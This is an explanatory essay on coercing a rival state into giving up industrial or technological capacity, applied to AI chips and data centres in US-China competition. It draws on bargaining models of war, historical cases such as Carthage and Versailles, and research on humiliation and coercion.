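# Forcing a rival state to give up its industrial or technological base, and the risk that it will defy the terms

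## What does it mean to dismantle a rival's industrial base?

Dismantling a rival's industrial base means removing or destroying its factories, machines or laboratories so that it can no longer make certain products. Stronger powers have mostly done this after winning a war, usually along with other demands such as payments, limits on weapons or bans on research. Some states that accepted such terms complied, while others evaded them and later tried to overturn the settlement, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles of 1919. In artificial intelligence (AI), the United States already limits the advanced chips that China can buy, and a harsher policy would require China to give up computing capacity it already has.

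### The main measures

Reparations are payments that a defeated state must make to the victors in money, goods or equipment. The Treaty of Frankfurt, which ended the Franco-Prussian War in 1871, required France to pay Germany five billion francs. German troops stayed in eastern France as security, and France finished paying in 1873, ahead of schedule. Finland's 1944 armistice with the Soviet Union required it to deliver goods worth 300 million dollars, including ships, machinery and paper, and it made the last deliveries in 1952. Finland had to expand its shipyards and engineering works to fill the orders, so it ended up with more heavy industry than before.

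Dismantling a rival's industrial base means taking away its capacity to produce. In 1945 and 1946, Soviet forces in Manchuria, a region of China that Japan had occupied and industrialised, stripped power stations and factories and shipped the equipment to the Soviet Union. Dismantling can also serve as reparations if the victor credits the seized machines against what the loser owes.

Forced disarmament limits a state's weapons, forces or military research, either after defeat or under threat. In 1808 Napoleon made Prussia agree to limit its army to 42,000 men. Bans on production or research can also cover weapons a state does not yet have. In 1946 the Allied Control Council, the four-power body that then governed Germany, banned applied research there in fields such as nuclear physics and rocket propulsion.

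Victors have also taken knowledge by confiscating patents. During the First World War the American government seized German-owned patents. In 1919 it sold about 4,500 of them, mostly chemical, to the new Chemical Foundation, which licensed them to American firms. Confiscating a patent opens a market to competitors, but the former owner keeps its laboratories and chemists.

Denial means stopping a rival from acquiring new capacity, for instance through export controls, but leaving its existing capacity intact. From 1950, the United States and its allies ran a joint committee, CoCom, that kept lists of strategic goods its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc.

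### Removing a stock and cutting a flow

A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as all the machine tools in a country. A flow is what a country adds or loses over a period. A simple sum connects them:

capacity next year = capacity this year − wear and scrapping + home production + purchases abroad

Dismantling existing plant reduces a state's industrial capacity at once, but the effect is temporary if the state can still build or buy replacements. A stronger power that wants a lasting result therefore also has to control home production, through a production ban, and purchases abroad, through denial. Denial is slow because the target keeps the equipment it has and falls behind only as that equipment wears out and other countries build more. The target can also respond to denial by investing in home production.

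A supplier can refuse to sell to a rival without leaving its own territory, but removing equipment the rival already owns requires troops or inspectors inside the rival's borders, the rival's cooperation, or an attack.

### Defeated states and undefeated rivals

Except for the Cold War embargo, every case above involved a state that had lost a war or, with the American patent seizures, property within the stronger side's reach. France in 1871 had enemy troops on its soil, and refusing to pay would have meant resuming a war it had already lost. An undefeated rival compares the demand with a war whose outcome is uncertain. It can refuse, hide equipment, retaliate economically or fight, and it may prefer to fight early, while it still has the capacity it is being told to give up.

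Even denial can have this effect. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off Japan's oil. Japan's leaders watched their reserves run down and went to war in December. China has already used a milder response, economic retaliation. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, argues that Beijing's export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, frightened Washington into a less aggressive technology policy. Evidence from defeated states therefore applies only partly to a demand on China. It is a better guide to how states behave under imposed terms than to whether a strong state would accept them.

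### Three explanations of defection

Defection means evading, breaking or leaving terms that a state has accepted, and can be as minor as hiding a workshop. Revisionism is a more ambitious attempt to overturn the existing distribution of territory, power or rank. Writers on failed settlements often treat three explanations of why states defect as one.

Resentment is anger at terms felt to be unjust or humiliating, strong enough that a state will accept losses to undo them. That willingness distinguishes resentment from other explanations for defiance. A government that complains about a treaty but breaks it only when it would lose nothing by doing so has not shown resentment in this sense.

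A state that disarms becomes easier to coerce, and the stronger side cannot credibly promise to stop at the present demand. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The insecurity it creates may lead the weaker state to break the terms even if it feels no grievance, because it wants to be able to resist the next demand.

Opportunity needs neither anger nor fear. The limits were always inconvenient, and the state drops them once it expects to get away with it.

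The explanations lead to different expectations about when defection happens:

| Circumstance | If resentment drives defection | If insecurity drives it | If opportunity drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger side eases the terms but still enforces the rest | Defiance continues | Defiance falls, provided the easing looks lasting | Compliance continues |
| Enforcement weakens | Defiance was under way already and comes into the open | Defiance does not rise, since further demands look less likely | Defiance rises |
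| The stronger side threatens new demands | Defiance rises if the demands add to the insult | Defiance rises, even at high risk | Defiance does not rise while enforcement holds |
| Defiance costs more than the state gains materially | The state may defy anyway | The state defies only if waiting looks worse | The state complies |

These tests are harder to apply to a real case. After the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a navy on the Black Sea. Russia renounced the clauses in October 1870, weeks after Prussia had defeated France, one of the powers that had imposed them. The timing suggests that Russia was taking an opportunity. But Russian diplomats had worked against the clauses for years, which suggests a long-standing grievance, and Russia also had reason to fear an attack on its undefended coast. Russia's later conduct is weak evidence against fear as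 the main motive. It still had no substantial Black Sea fleet when it went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1877, and a government that mainly feared attack from the sea would probably have built one faster.

Victors often ease terms just as they lose the will to enforce them, which makes it hard to tell whether a state defied the terms out of resentment or because it saw an opportunity. Leaders' speeches are weak evidence, because a government has reason to talk about injustice whatever its motive. The losses a state bore and the dates on which it acted are better evidence.

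### Chips, data centres and chip factories

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. One such chip is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, reports that the H100 cost 34,000 dollars and that a single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Analysts measure compute in "H100-equivalents", each of which is any amount of hardware with the same computing power as one H100.

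Developers need these chips in great numbers. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training compute has come from using more chips, and the rest from better chips and longer training runs.

A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that houses the chips and supplies them with power and cooling. One of the largest, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, will use as much electricity as the population of Seattle and cost 32 billion dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. In China, Huawei has a centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and 6.4 billion dollars. Epoch AI worked partly from satellite images, which showed cooling towers going up and fans turning.

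A chip factory, or fab, makes chips by etching tiny circuits onto silicon. At this stage, the supply chain narrows to a few firms. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, but most designers send their plans to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Epoch AI reports that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the specialised memory that goes into each chip. The United States and several allies control exports of the lithography machines and the memory, so Huawei has its chips made through a separate manufacturing chain.

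Chip fabrication is concentrated because it works close to the scale of single atoms, and most companies find it easier to hire TSMC than to reproduce its know-how. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list four properties that make compute easier to control than the other ingredients of AI: its supply chain is concentrated, large clusters of chips are detectable because they use so much power and space, their owners can exclude others from using them, and computing power is easy to measure. Data, algorithms and trained models lack the physical bulk of chips, and anyone who holds them can copy them. A state stripped of its data centres would therefore keep its engineers, its algorithms and any models it had already trained, much as the German chemical firms kept their chemists.

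### Civilian and military uses

Unlike a limit on battleships, which affects few civilians, a limit on AI chips affects a large part of the economy, because the chips that train a commercial chatbot can also process military data. Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on the centre's study of thousands of procurement documents from China's military, the People's Liberation Army. The documents include requests for AI to pilot unmanned vehicles, identify targets, combine sensor data and support commanders' decisions.

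Bresnick describes two ways the Chinese military can benefit from American-designed chips. It can acquire the chips themselves, probably through third-party distributors, or it can adopt a civilian model that a Chinese company trained on them. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek appear repeatedly in the documents. The second route would be harder for an agreement to close, because the chips never leave a civilian data centre. Bresnick favours stricter export controls, but he concedes that several military uses, particularly computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. Removing large data centres would therefore eliminate much of China's civilian computing while leaving some military AI in place.

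### American and Chinese shares of compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the most recent estimate (October 2026), uses customs records and production data to calculate that 72 percent of AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including China's domestically made chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same research, gives the American share of new compute as 60 to 63 percent a year in 2022–2024 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but they were less powerful on average.

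Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner rather than location. It finds that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, while five American companies held more than 70 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smuggling is the largest known uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines indictments and press investigations and estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world stock. Adding it to the ownership estimate gives China roughly 8 percent, with a range of about 6 to 13 percent across the interval. The interval is wide mostly because nobody knows what proportion of smuggling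 goes undetected.

Other counts are higher. A May 2025 Epoch AI survey of computing clusters gave China 15 percent and the United States about three-quarters. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts the shares at 21 and 46 percent, according to Li (2026) in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. But he refers to "global computing capacity", which may not mean AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds because outsiders can see so little of the country's infrastructure. About a tenth is a reasonable working figure for China, though it could easily be off by several points in either direction.

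These shares can change quickly because so many new chips are sold relative to the number already in use. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace continues, the world will add as much compute in the next nine months as it has accumulated so far. If a state held 10 percent of the total and received no more chips while everyone else's stock doubled every nine months, it could keep all its machines and its share would still fall to about 5 percent after nine months and below 1 percent after three years.

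By the same arithmetic, dismantling alone is a weak measure if the rival can still import chips freely. A state that lost a tenth of the world's compute would need the equivalent of only five or six weeks of world production to replace it. China would take far longer to replace that much through domestic production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A January 2026 column in Asia Times quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced compute as China in 2026 if no chips reached China by export or smuggling. With unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the lead would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

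## Why would a state break terms it accepted under threat?

A state gives in to a threat because resisting looks worse. It keeps making that comparison for as long as the terms last, and it may later decide that resisting is better. Formal models of the commitment problem show when the fear of further demands would make a weaker state fight rather than disarm.

### Why two rational states might fight

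War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that agree on how a war would probably end could both do better by settling on roughly that result without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) identifies two main obstacles that could stop rational governments from reaching such a bargain. The first is private information. Each government knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and has a reason to misrepresent them. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything.

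No court or police force can hold states to an agreement. Either side can go to war at any time, so neither will accept a peace worse than what it expects from war. If one state's chance of winning is about to fall, both governments know that its rival will soon be able to offer it less. The declining state has to choose between fighting now, at better odds, and accepting a peace that will get worse.

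A state may break the terms even if it does not expect an invasion. According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. In his example, German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have made it keep the promise once its army had grown.

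In that example power shifts because one country is growing faster than another. Disarmament causes the same kind of shift by agreement.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 100 in every period. The weaker state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war, and the winner would take the whole prize from then on. War would reduce the weaker state's payoff by 10 in every period, whoever won. The weaker state discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 per period, so 100 in the next period is worth 80 to it today, and 100 in the period after that is worth 64. An income of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to it today.

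By fighting now, the weaker state can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 a period. The stronger state demands that it disarm, which would cut its chance of winning to 0.2. Fighting would then bring only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 a period, so the stronger state could offer 10 and the weaker one would have no reason to refuse. The stronger state can try to make up for this by paying in advance, but it cannot hand over more than the current period's whole prize:

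fighting now = 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150

disarming, at best = 100 + 0.8 × 10/(1 − 0.8) = 140

No payment today is enough, so the weaker state fights. A peace that gave it 30 per period forever would be worth as much to it as the war, but the stronger state cannot commit to that peace.

The stronger state can buy a smaller shift. If disarming cut the weaker state's chance only to 0.35, it could still hold out for 25 a period afterwards, which is worth 0.8 × 25/(1 − 0.8) = 100 today. A payment of 50 now brings the total to 150. The weaker state could have insisted on 30 anyway, so the stronger one pays an extra 20 for the partial disarmament. In this example, no single payment can buy a disarmament that cuts the weaker state's chance below 0.225.

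Fearon gives the general condition for war as:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the stronger state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the discount factor, and c is the weaker state's total cost of war, measured in periods' worth of the prize. In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.04. A cost of 10 every period adds up to 50 after discounting, which is half of one period's prize, so the right side is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The condition holds, so the states fight. A bargain is easier to reach when war costs more. If war cost the weaker state 20 a period, a payment of 100 would be just enough to prevent it.

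The example assumes that the stronger state dictates terms after disarmament and offers the minimum. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead asks what is the most that the side gaining power could credibly promise. It can credibly promise only terms that leave it at least as well off as fighting would. If the stronger state also loses 10 a period by fighting, then war after the disarmament would give it 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so it would rather leave the weaker state anything up to 30 than fight. A lasting 30 is exactly what the weaker state needs. In Powell's version, fighting becomes unavoidable only when the shift in power within one period is larger than everything the two sides save by staying at peace.

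The same demand leads to different outcomes in the two versions. If the weaker state expects 10 a period after it disarms, it fights, but if it expects 30, it can disarm without any extra payment. Which it expects depends on whether something outside the bargain, such as a guarantor or a reputation worth protecting, would keep the stronger state generous. Inspectors who check only the weaker side reduce the problem of private information, but they do not bind the state that made the demand.

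### Small steps and sudden jumps

A stronger state could try to avoid the problem by disarming its rival gradually. The table divides the fall from 0.4 to 0.2 into four equal steps, one per period.

| Weaker state's chance of winning | Value of fighting before the step | Present value of what it can hold out for afterwards | Payment needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.35 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
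| 0.35 to 0.30 | 125 | 80 | 45 |
| 0.30 to 0.25 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.25 to 0.20 | 75 | 40 | 35 |

Each payment is less than 100, so the stronger state can buy disarmament in four steps even though it could not buy it in one. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) proves a general form of this result for two states bargaining over territory, where holding more territory improves a state's chances in war. As long as small transfers change those chances only slightly, the states never fight. Instead, one state gives way a little at a time, because no single small transfer is worth a war. This pattern is known as "salami tactics".

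How much a state eventually concedes depends on how strongly resources affect its chance of winning a war. In Fearon's model, if a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's chances, the initially weaker state eventually loses almost everything. If the effect is weak, concessions tend towards a stable and roughly equal division. States also concede more slowly when what they are conceding is a source of power. In the simple case where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and with a discount factor of 0.8, a state takes five periods to give up what it would have given up in one if territory did not affect power.

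The commitment problem returns, however, because the stronger state has to pay for each step. Suppose it demands the second step but offers only the 25 that the weaker state could already insist on. Accepting is then worth 25 + 80 = 105 and fighting is worth 125, so the weaker state fights. A government that sees the first concession as a sign of weakness and stops paying for later ones can therefore cause the war that gradual disarmament was supposed to avoid. The stronger state also cannot pay for the first step by promising a larger income later, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once the step was complete.

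Greater patience raises the payment each step requires. With a discount factor of 0.95, moving from 0.40 to 0.35 would require a payment of 125, more than the whole prize. Fearon likewise finds that if states can only make concessions in fixed lumps, a sufficiently patient state will fight over even the smallest one. In practice, disarmament often comes in such lumps, because half a shipyard or half a reactor may be of little use to anyone.

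Some concessions also suddenly change the odds of winning a war. Fearon mentions rivers, mountain ranges and the Golan Heights, a plateau overlooking northern Israel, where a small piece of ground might bring a large military advantage. In his 1996 model, a jump of any size in the odds can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a single loss, which becomes trivial compared with an endless future. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, fighting is certain only when the jump is larger than d/(1 − d), or about 11 percentage points for a war that destroys a tenth of the prize. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems of this kind add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI.

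The stronger state gains nothing from disarmament in this example. The prize is worth 500, and the weaker state must receive 150 of it whether it keeps its arms or sells them, so the stronger state is left with 350 either way. But the example leaves out the yearly cost of deterring an armed rival, which Powell describes as one reason to want disarmament. He cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower, who feared that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state facing such costs can gain from a rival's disarmament even if it must concede a lot in return, but it may also come to prefer a preventive war.

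### Carthage in 149 BC

The city of Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, lost a long war to Rome in 201 BC. The peace treaty left it ten warships, made it pay silver for fifty years and forbade it to fight without Roman permission. Carthage paid, but around 150 BC it fought its neighbour Numidia, a Roman ally, without permission, and Rome used this as its reason to declare war.

Carthage surrendered before the fighting began. The Roman Senate promised that the Carthaginians would keep their freedom, laws and territory if they sent 300 children of leading families as hostages and obeyed the further orders of the consuls commanding the Roman army. The Carthaginians sent the children and then, when the consuls ordered it, handed over their weapons. The ancient historian Appian gives the total as 200,000 sets of armour and 2,000 catapults, though these figures may well be exaggerated. The consuls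 waited until Carthage had disarmed to give their last order. The Carthaginians had to abandon their city, which the Romans intended to destroy, and settle at least 80 stades (about 15 kilometres) from the sea.

Carthage refused to move inland, turned its public buildings into arms workshops and held out until 146 BC, when the Romans took the city and razed it. A disarmed state should accept any offer that leaves it at least as well off as a losing war would. But Carthage lived by seaborne trade, and it apparently considered moving inland worse than fighting at very poor odds.

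Carthage's case fits Fearon's model imperfectly. In the model both sides foresee the later demand, so a state in Carthage's position would have fought while it still had its catapults. According to Appian, the Senate had secretly told the consuls from the start to destroy the city. Carthage therefore suffered from Rome's private information as well as from Rome's inability to bind itself. Anger also played a part, since Appian describes crowds killing councillors who had advised giving up the arms. But Carthage had kept to already severe terms for fifty years and defied Rome openly when compliance no longer protected it, which suggests that resentment of those terms was not enough to make it do so earlier.

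### Why powerful states meet refusal

Because Rome was so powerful, its threat was credible but its promise was worthless. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that coercion needs a credible threat of punishment for refusal and a credible assurance of restraint after compliance. Greater power strengthens the threat but weakens the assurance, so they conclude that a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. The paper supports this argument with a survey experiment in which a representative sample of American citizens responded to an imaginary coercive dispute with China. This is modest evidence about governments, whose leaders have more information and more to lose than survey respondents.

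Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, gives a different reason why weak states refuse strong states' demands. A state that gives in may acquire a reputation for doing so, which invites further demands. The stronger side can make up for this harm to its target's reputation by asking for less or offering something in return, and then even a state that cares about its reputation will comply. But Sechser argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate this harm and so offer too little. A better-informed challenger could correct that mistake, whereas in the commitment problem both sides may understand each other perfectly and still fail to agree.

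Sechser illustrates the argument with Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union demanded territory, including small islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, although it was far weaker, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon explains the refusal as a commitment problem, in which the Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more, since he had just imposed his programme on the Baltic states. The two explanations are hard to separate here because a Finnish government worried about either its reputation or Soviet bases would have expected a concession to lead to further demands.

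In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell adds that governments may refuse terms for domestic reasons. Accepting them may be better than fighting for the country as a whole but worse for its rulers, if they would probably lose power after conceding and keep it after a victory. Their domestic rivals could offer to share the benefits of peace with them, but would have no reason to honour that offer once in office.

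Evidence on how often threats work comes largely from the dataset in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011). It contains 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another make some material change to the existing situation and threatened force if it did not. Sechser counts each new threat as a separate episode. The disputes over German reparations after the First World War appear several times because Britain and France threatened Germany again with each new set of demands.

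A critic on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva points out that in Sechser's tables a state's threats succeed more often the weaker it is relative to its target, and that states without nuclear weapons do better than states with them. The critic takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the data, since it would make military weakness an advantage in coercion. A partial explanation is that Sechser leaves out implied demands, so a target that gives in to a powerful neighbour before being threatened never appears in the dataset. The targets that remain are unusually determined or face unusually large demands. The pattern is consistent with Sechser's theory but does not show that strength itself makes threats fail.

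Weak states sometimes give in, and Treisman (2004) argues that unilateral concessions made only to avoid a war can be a rational way to survive. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that scholars overrate the danger of shifting power, because the state that is gaining has strong incentives to reassure the one that is losing. A state that demands disarmament is in the same position as Fuerst's rising state, and it too would suffer in a war. Rome had little reason to reassure Carthage because it wanted the city destroyed and expected an easy victory.

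### Cheating after acceptance

After disarming, the weaker state can still rebuild in secret, and the same numbers show what it could gain. If it raises its chance of winning from 0.2 back to 0.4, it can insist on 30 a period instead of 10. The extra 20 a period is worth 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100 today, assuming that it rebuilds at once. It gains from cheating if the cost of rebuilding plus the expected punishment is less than 100. If disarming had lowered its chance of winning only to 0.35, undoing the loss would be worth 25. Deeper disarmament therefore leaves the state weaker but gives it a greater incentive to evade the terms.

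If a lasting guarantee already gave the disarmed state 30 a period, the state would gain nothing by returning to 0.4. It would still gain by going beyond 0.4, so the terms would need enforcing even with the guarantee.

The loser also has a commitment problem. Powell explains that a temporarily weak state may have to promise many years of concessions to avoid a war now, but it will want to stop making them as it recovers. The victor can foresee this, and if it fears the loser's recovery, it will want deeper and longer limits or may decide to fight again before the recovery is complete. Those limits give the loser more reason to worry about what the victor will demand next. Fearon suggests that the side gaining power can sometimes solve this problem by giving up some of its new strength, as European states did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries when they let their neighbours make matching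 territorial gains.

### How long imposed settlements last

Statistical studies of past conflicts mostly find that dictated terms tend to last, although the theory might suggest that they would soon collapse. These studies usually use hazard analysis, which estimates how likely a peace is to fail at each point, given that it has lasted until then.

Senese and Quackenbush (2003), in *Sowing the Seeds of Conflict*, studied disputes between 1816 and 1992 in which states threatened, displayed or used military force. They found that peace lasted longer when one side imposed a settlement than when the sides negotiated one or reached none. They reason that a negotiated compromise may leave both sides wanting more, so each has to deter the other. After an imposed settlement, they argue, only the loser wants a change, so only the winner has to deter the other side.

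The winner's power could explain the result equally well. A state can usually dictate terms only after winning clearly, and a badly beaten opponent may stay peaceful under any terms because it cannot fight. *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003) analysed 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 and found that peace lasted longer after a decisive victory than after a stalemate. It also found that agreements still mattered after allowing for the military result, particularly those that included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers or outside guarantees.

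In *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008) tried to separate the effect of imposing terms from the effect of winning by considering both how each dispute ended militarily and how the parties settled it. Imposed settlements were still followed by the longest peace, which is the best evidence that imposing terms has some effect of its own. But the underlying data use broad classes of military outcome, such as victory, yielding and stalemate, so a navy that chases off another country's patrol boats can count as a victor along with an army that occupies an enemy capital. If imposed settlements tend to follow more complete victories, part of their apparent effect is still due to the victory.

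Research on regime change suggests that peace is more likely to last after a more complete victory. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) found that peace after wars between states from 1914 to 2001 lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. A victor can rarely do that without defeating the enemy thoroughly. Replacing the government may also reduce the loser's commitment problem directly, because the new rulers owe their position to the victor and may not want to reverse the result.

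Werner (1999), in *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, also found that peace was more likely to break down when the relative strength of the former enemies changed, which gave one of them a reason to seek new terms. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires were more fragile when outside powers had pressed the two sides to stop fighting. They argued that a settlement lasts while it roughly matches what both sides expect from more fighting, and that outside pressure can stop a war before their expectations match. This helps explain why imposed settlements last, since a thoroughly beaten state knows what it would get from another war.

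Taken together, the studies offer more evidence that imposed settlements last because the victor remains stronger than that they last because of their terms. They provide no evidence that harsher terms last longer, because they classify a settlement as "imposed" according to who decided the terms, regardless of how severe the terms were. A long peace also does not mean that the loser complied. Germany and France did not go to war again until 1939, twenty years after the Treaty of Versailles, but Germany was evading the treaty's limits on its arms for most of that time.

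## Does humiliation make states defy imposed terms?

Humiliation probably makes states more assertive, but there is little evidence that it makes them break terms they have accepted. People become more willing to fight after a foreign power attacks their country, and defeated states start more disputes than other states do. But great powers that have lost territory rarely attack the country that took it, and more often attack a weaker one.

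The bargaining models leave out people's reactions to how a rival treats them, which may give two demands of the same size different effects.

### How terms could provoke defiance

People often take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky offered people an imaginary choice between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has the worse average result, a loss of 3,200, but 92 percent chose it. With gains of the same amounts, 80 percent preferred the certain 3,000. Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Political scientists have applied the theory to states. Under the theory, a government that still thinks of its lost factories or territory as its own would be expected to gamble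 to get them back.

Status is a country's rank in the eyes of other countries. Renshon argues in *Fighting for Status* (2017) that states start conflicts when they have less status than they think they deserve, because winning can raise their rank. Ward argues in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017) that a rising state may turn against the whole international order if it concludes that others will never accept it as an equal, since cooperating would not improve its position.

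*The Consequences of Humiliation* (Barnhart 2020) defines humiliation as the emotion people feel when their country loses status and they think the loss is undeserved. Unlike people who feel shame, humiliated people blame someone else. They also doubt themselves, which distinguishes humiliation from anger. According to Barnhart, a state can be humiliated by failing at something a country of its rank should manage, such as defeating a weaker army, or by losing privileges it expects, such as a say in major international questions. A would-be great power is easier to humiliate than a small state because it expects more.

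In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone else has threatened or taken away. According to *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* (2026), a handbook chapter, people may react this way even when they do not particularly want the freedom, so a state might resist a ban on research it had no plans to do. The reaction may be weaker when a restriction is certain. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) found that people resented a restriction that might come into force but tended to talk themselves into accepting one that definitely would.

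Domestic political competition can produce defiance even if the leaders feel none of these emotions. If a government accepts the terms, its domestic opponents can call it weak, and politicians may then compete to sound tougher. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted further naval limits in 1930, over fierce objections from naval officers and the opposition party, and an ultranationalist shot him that November. In 1934, after failing to win an equal ceiling for all three navies, Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. The lower ratio offended Japanese pride, but many admirals also thought they needed a fleet 70 percent as large as America's to defend Japan, so insecurity could explain the decision too.

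These theories make different predictions about which terms cause the most trouble:

| Theory | Effect of demanding more | Form most likely to provoke defiance |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Defiance rises, but each further loss adds less | Taking equipment the state already has, as opposed to blocking purchases |
| Status | Defiance rises if the state falls below countries it considers its equals | A written lower rank, such as a fixed ratio or a rule that binds only one side |
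| Humiliation | Even small demands can provoke if they seem undeserved | Public, repeated or long-lasting marks of inferiority |
| Reactance | Defiance rises with the importance of the freedom | An explicit ban backed by a threat |
| Domestic competition | Size matters less than whether the public notices | Terms that the government has to sign and defend in public |

Resentment in the strict sense requires a willingness to accept losses, so only some of these motives count. A government that fights to raise its rank, as in Renshon's theory, expects to gain from fighting. One that defies the terms to stay in office may also be acting in its own interest, even if the country loses.

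### How an insult can prevent a bargain

Masterson (2022), in *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences*, argues that humiliation shrinks the bargaining range, the set of deals that both sides prefer to war, by changing what people want. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize of 100, war is worth 30 a period to the weaker state. If the stronger state also loses 10 a period by fighting, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to it, so both prefer peace when the weaker state receives between 30 and 50.

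Suppose the weaker state finds the terms degrading, and accepting them feels as bad as losing another 15 a period. It now needs 30 + 15 = 45 to accept, so the bargaining range shrinks from 20 to 5. If the humiliation feels worse than losing 20 a period, no division can satisfy both sides and they fight, even if each fully trusts the other's promises. The stronger state might save the bargain by changing the wording or the ceremony, without giving up anything material. That would not help if the weaker state objects to the loss itself.

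Masterson tested the theory with survey and laboratory experiments that measured how humiliation affected unrelated decisions. This helps separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of anything people learn about the dispute that caused it. However, it is unclear how far such findings apply to nations. McCauley (2017), in *Toward a Psychology of Humiliation in Asymmetric Conflict*, points out that most research concerns relations between individuals, and that humiliation on behalf of a group may be a different experience.

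### Survey experiments on coercion

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether threats and attacks can make people more willing to resist, even though they make resisting more dangerous. In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans online and described a tense dispute with China over American military flights in the East China Sea. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In one, nothing further happened. In another, China shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. In two others, a Chinese plane made dangerously close passes, ending in a near miss in one version and a collision that killed the American pilot in the other. In the last, an American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm.

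The attack raised the share of respondents willing to use force from 40 to 64 percent. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war with China rose from 42 to 58 percent, and the share willing to accept some American military deaths rose from 27 to 38 percent. But only 6 percent would stand firm whatever the risk of war, up from 3 percent without the attack.

An attack might also persuade people that China is more dangerous than they had thought, which would be a reason to resist even without anger. Comparing the collision with the near miss tests this, because only luck separated them. The collision raised support for using force from 46 to 58 percent, although the two groups had similar views of China's military strength and intentions. It also made people more willing to accept economic costs, but its effects on their tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were too small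 to distinguish from chance.

The storm had no detectable effect on any of the four measures. This is evidence against the simplest application of prospect theory, that any loss makes people take more risks. A pilot's death is a poor proxy for the loss of a factory or a province, though, because no gamble can bring the pilot back.

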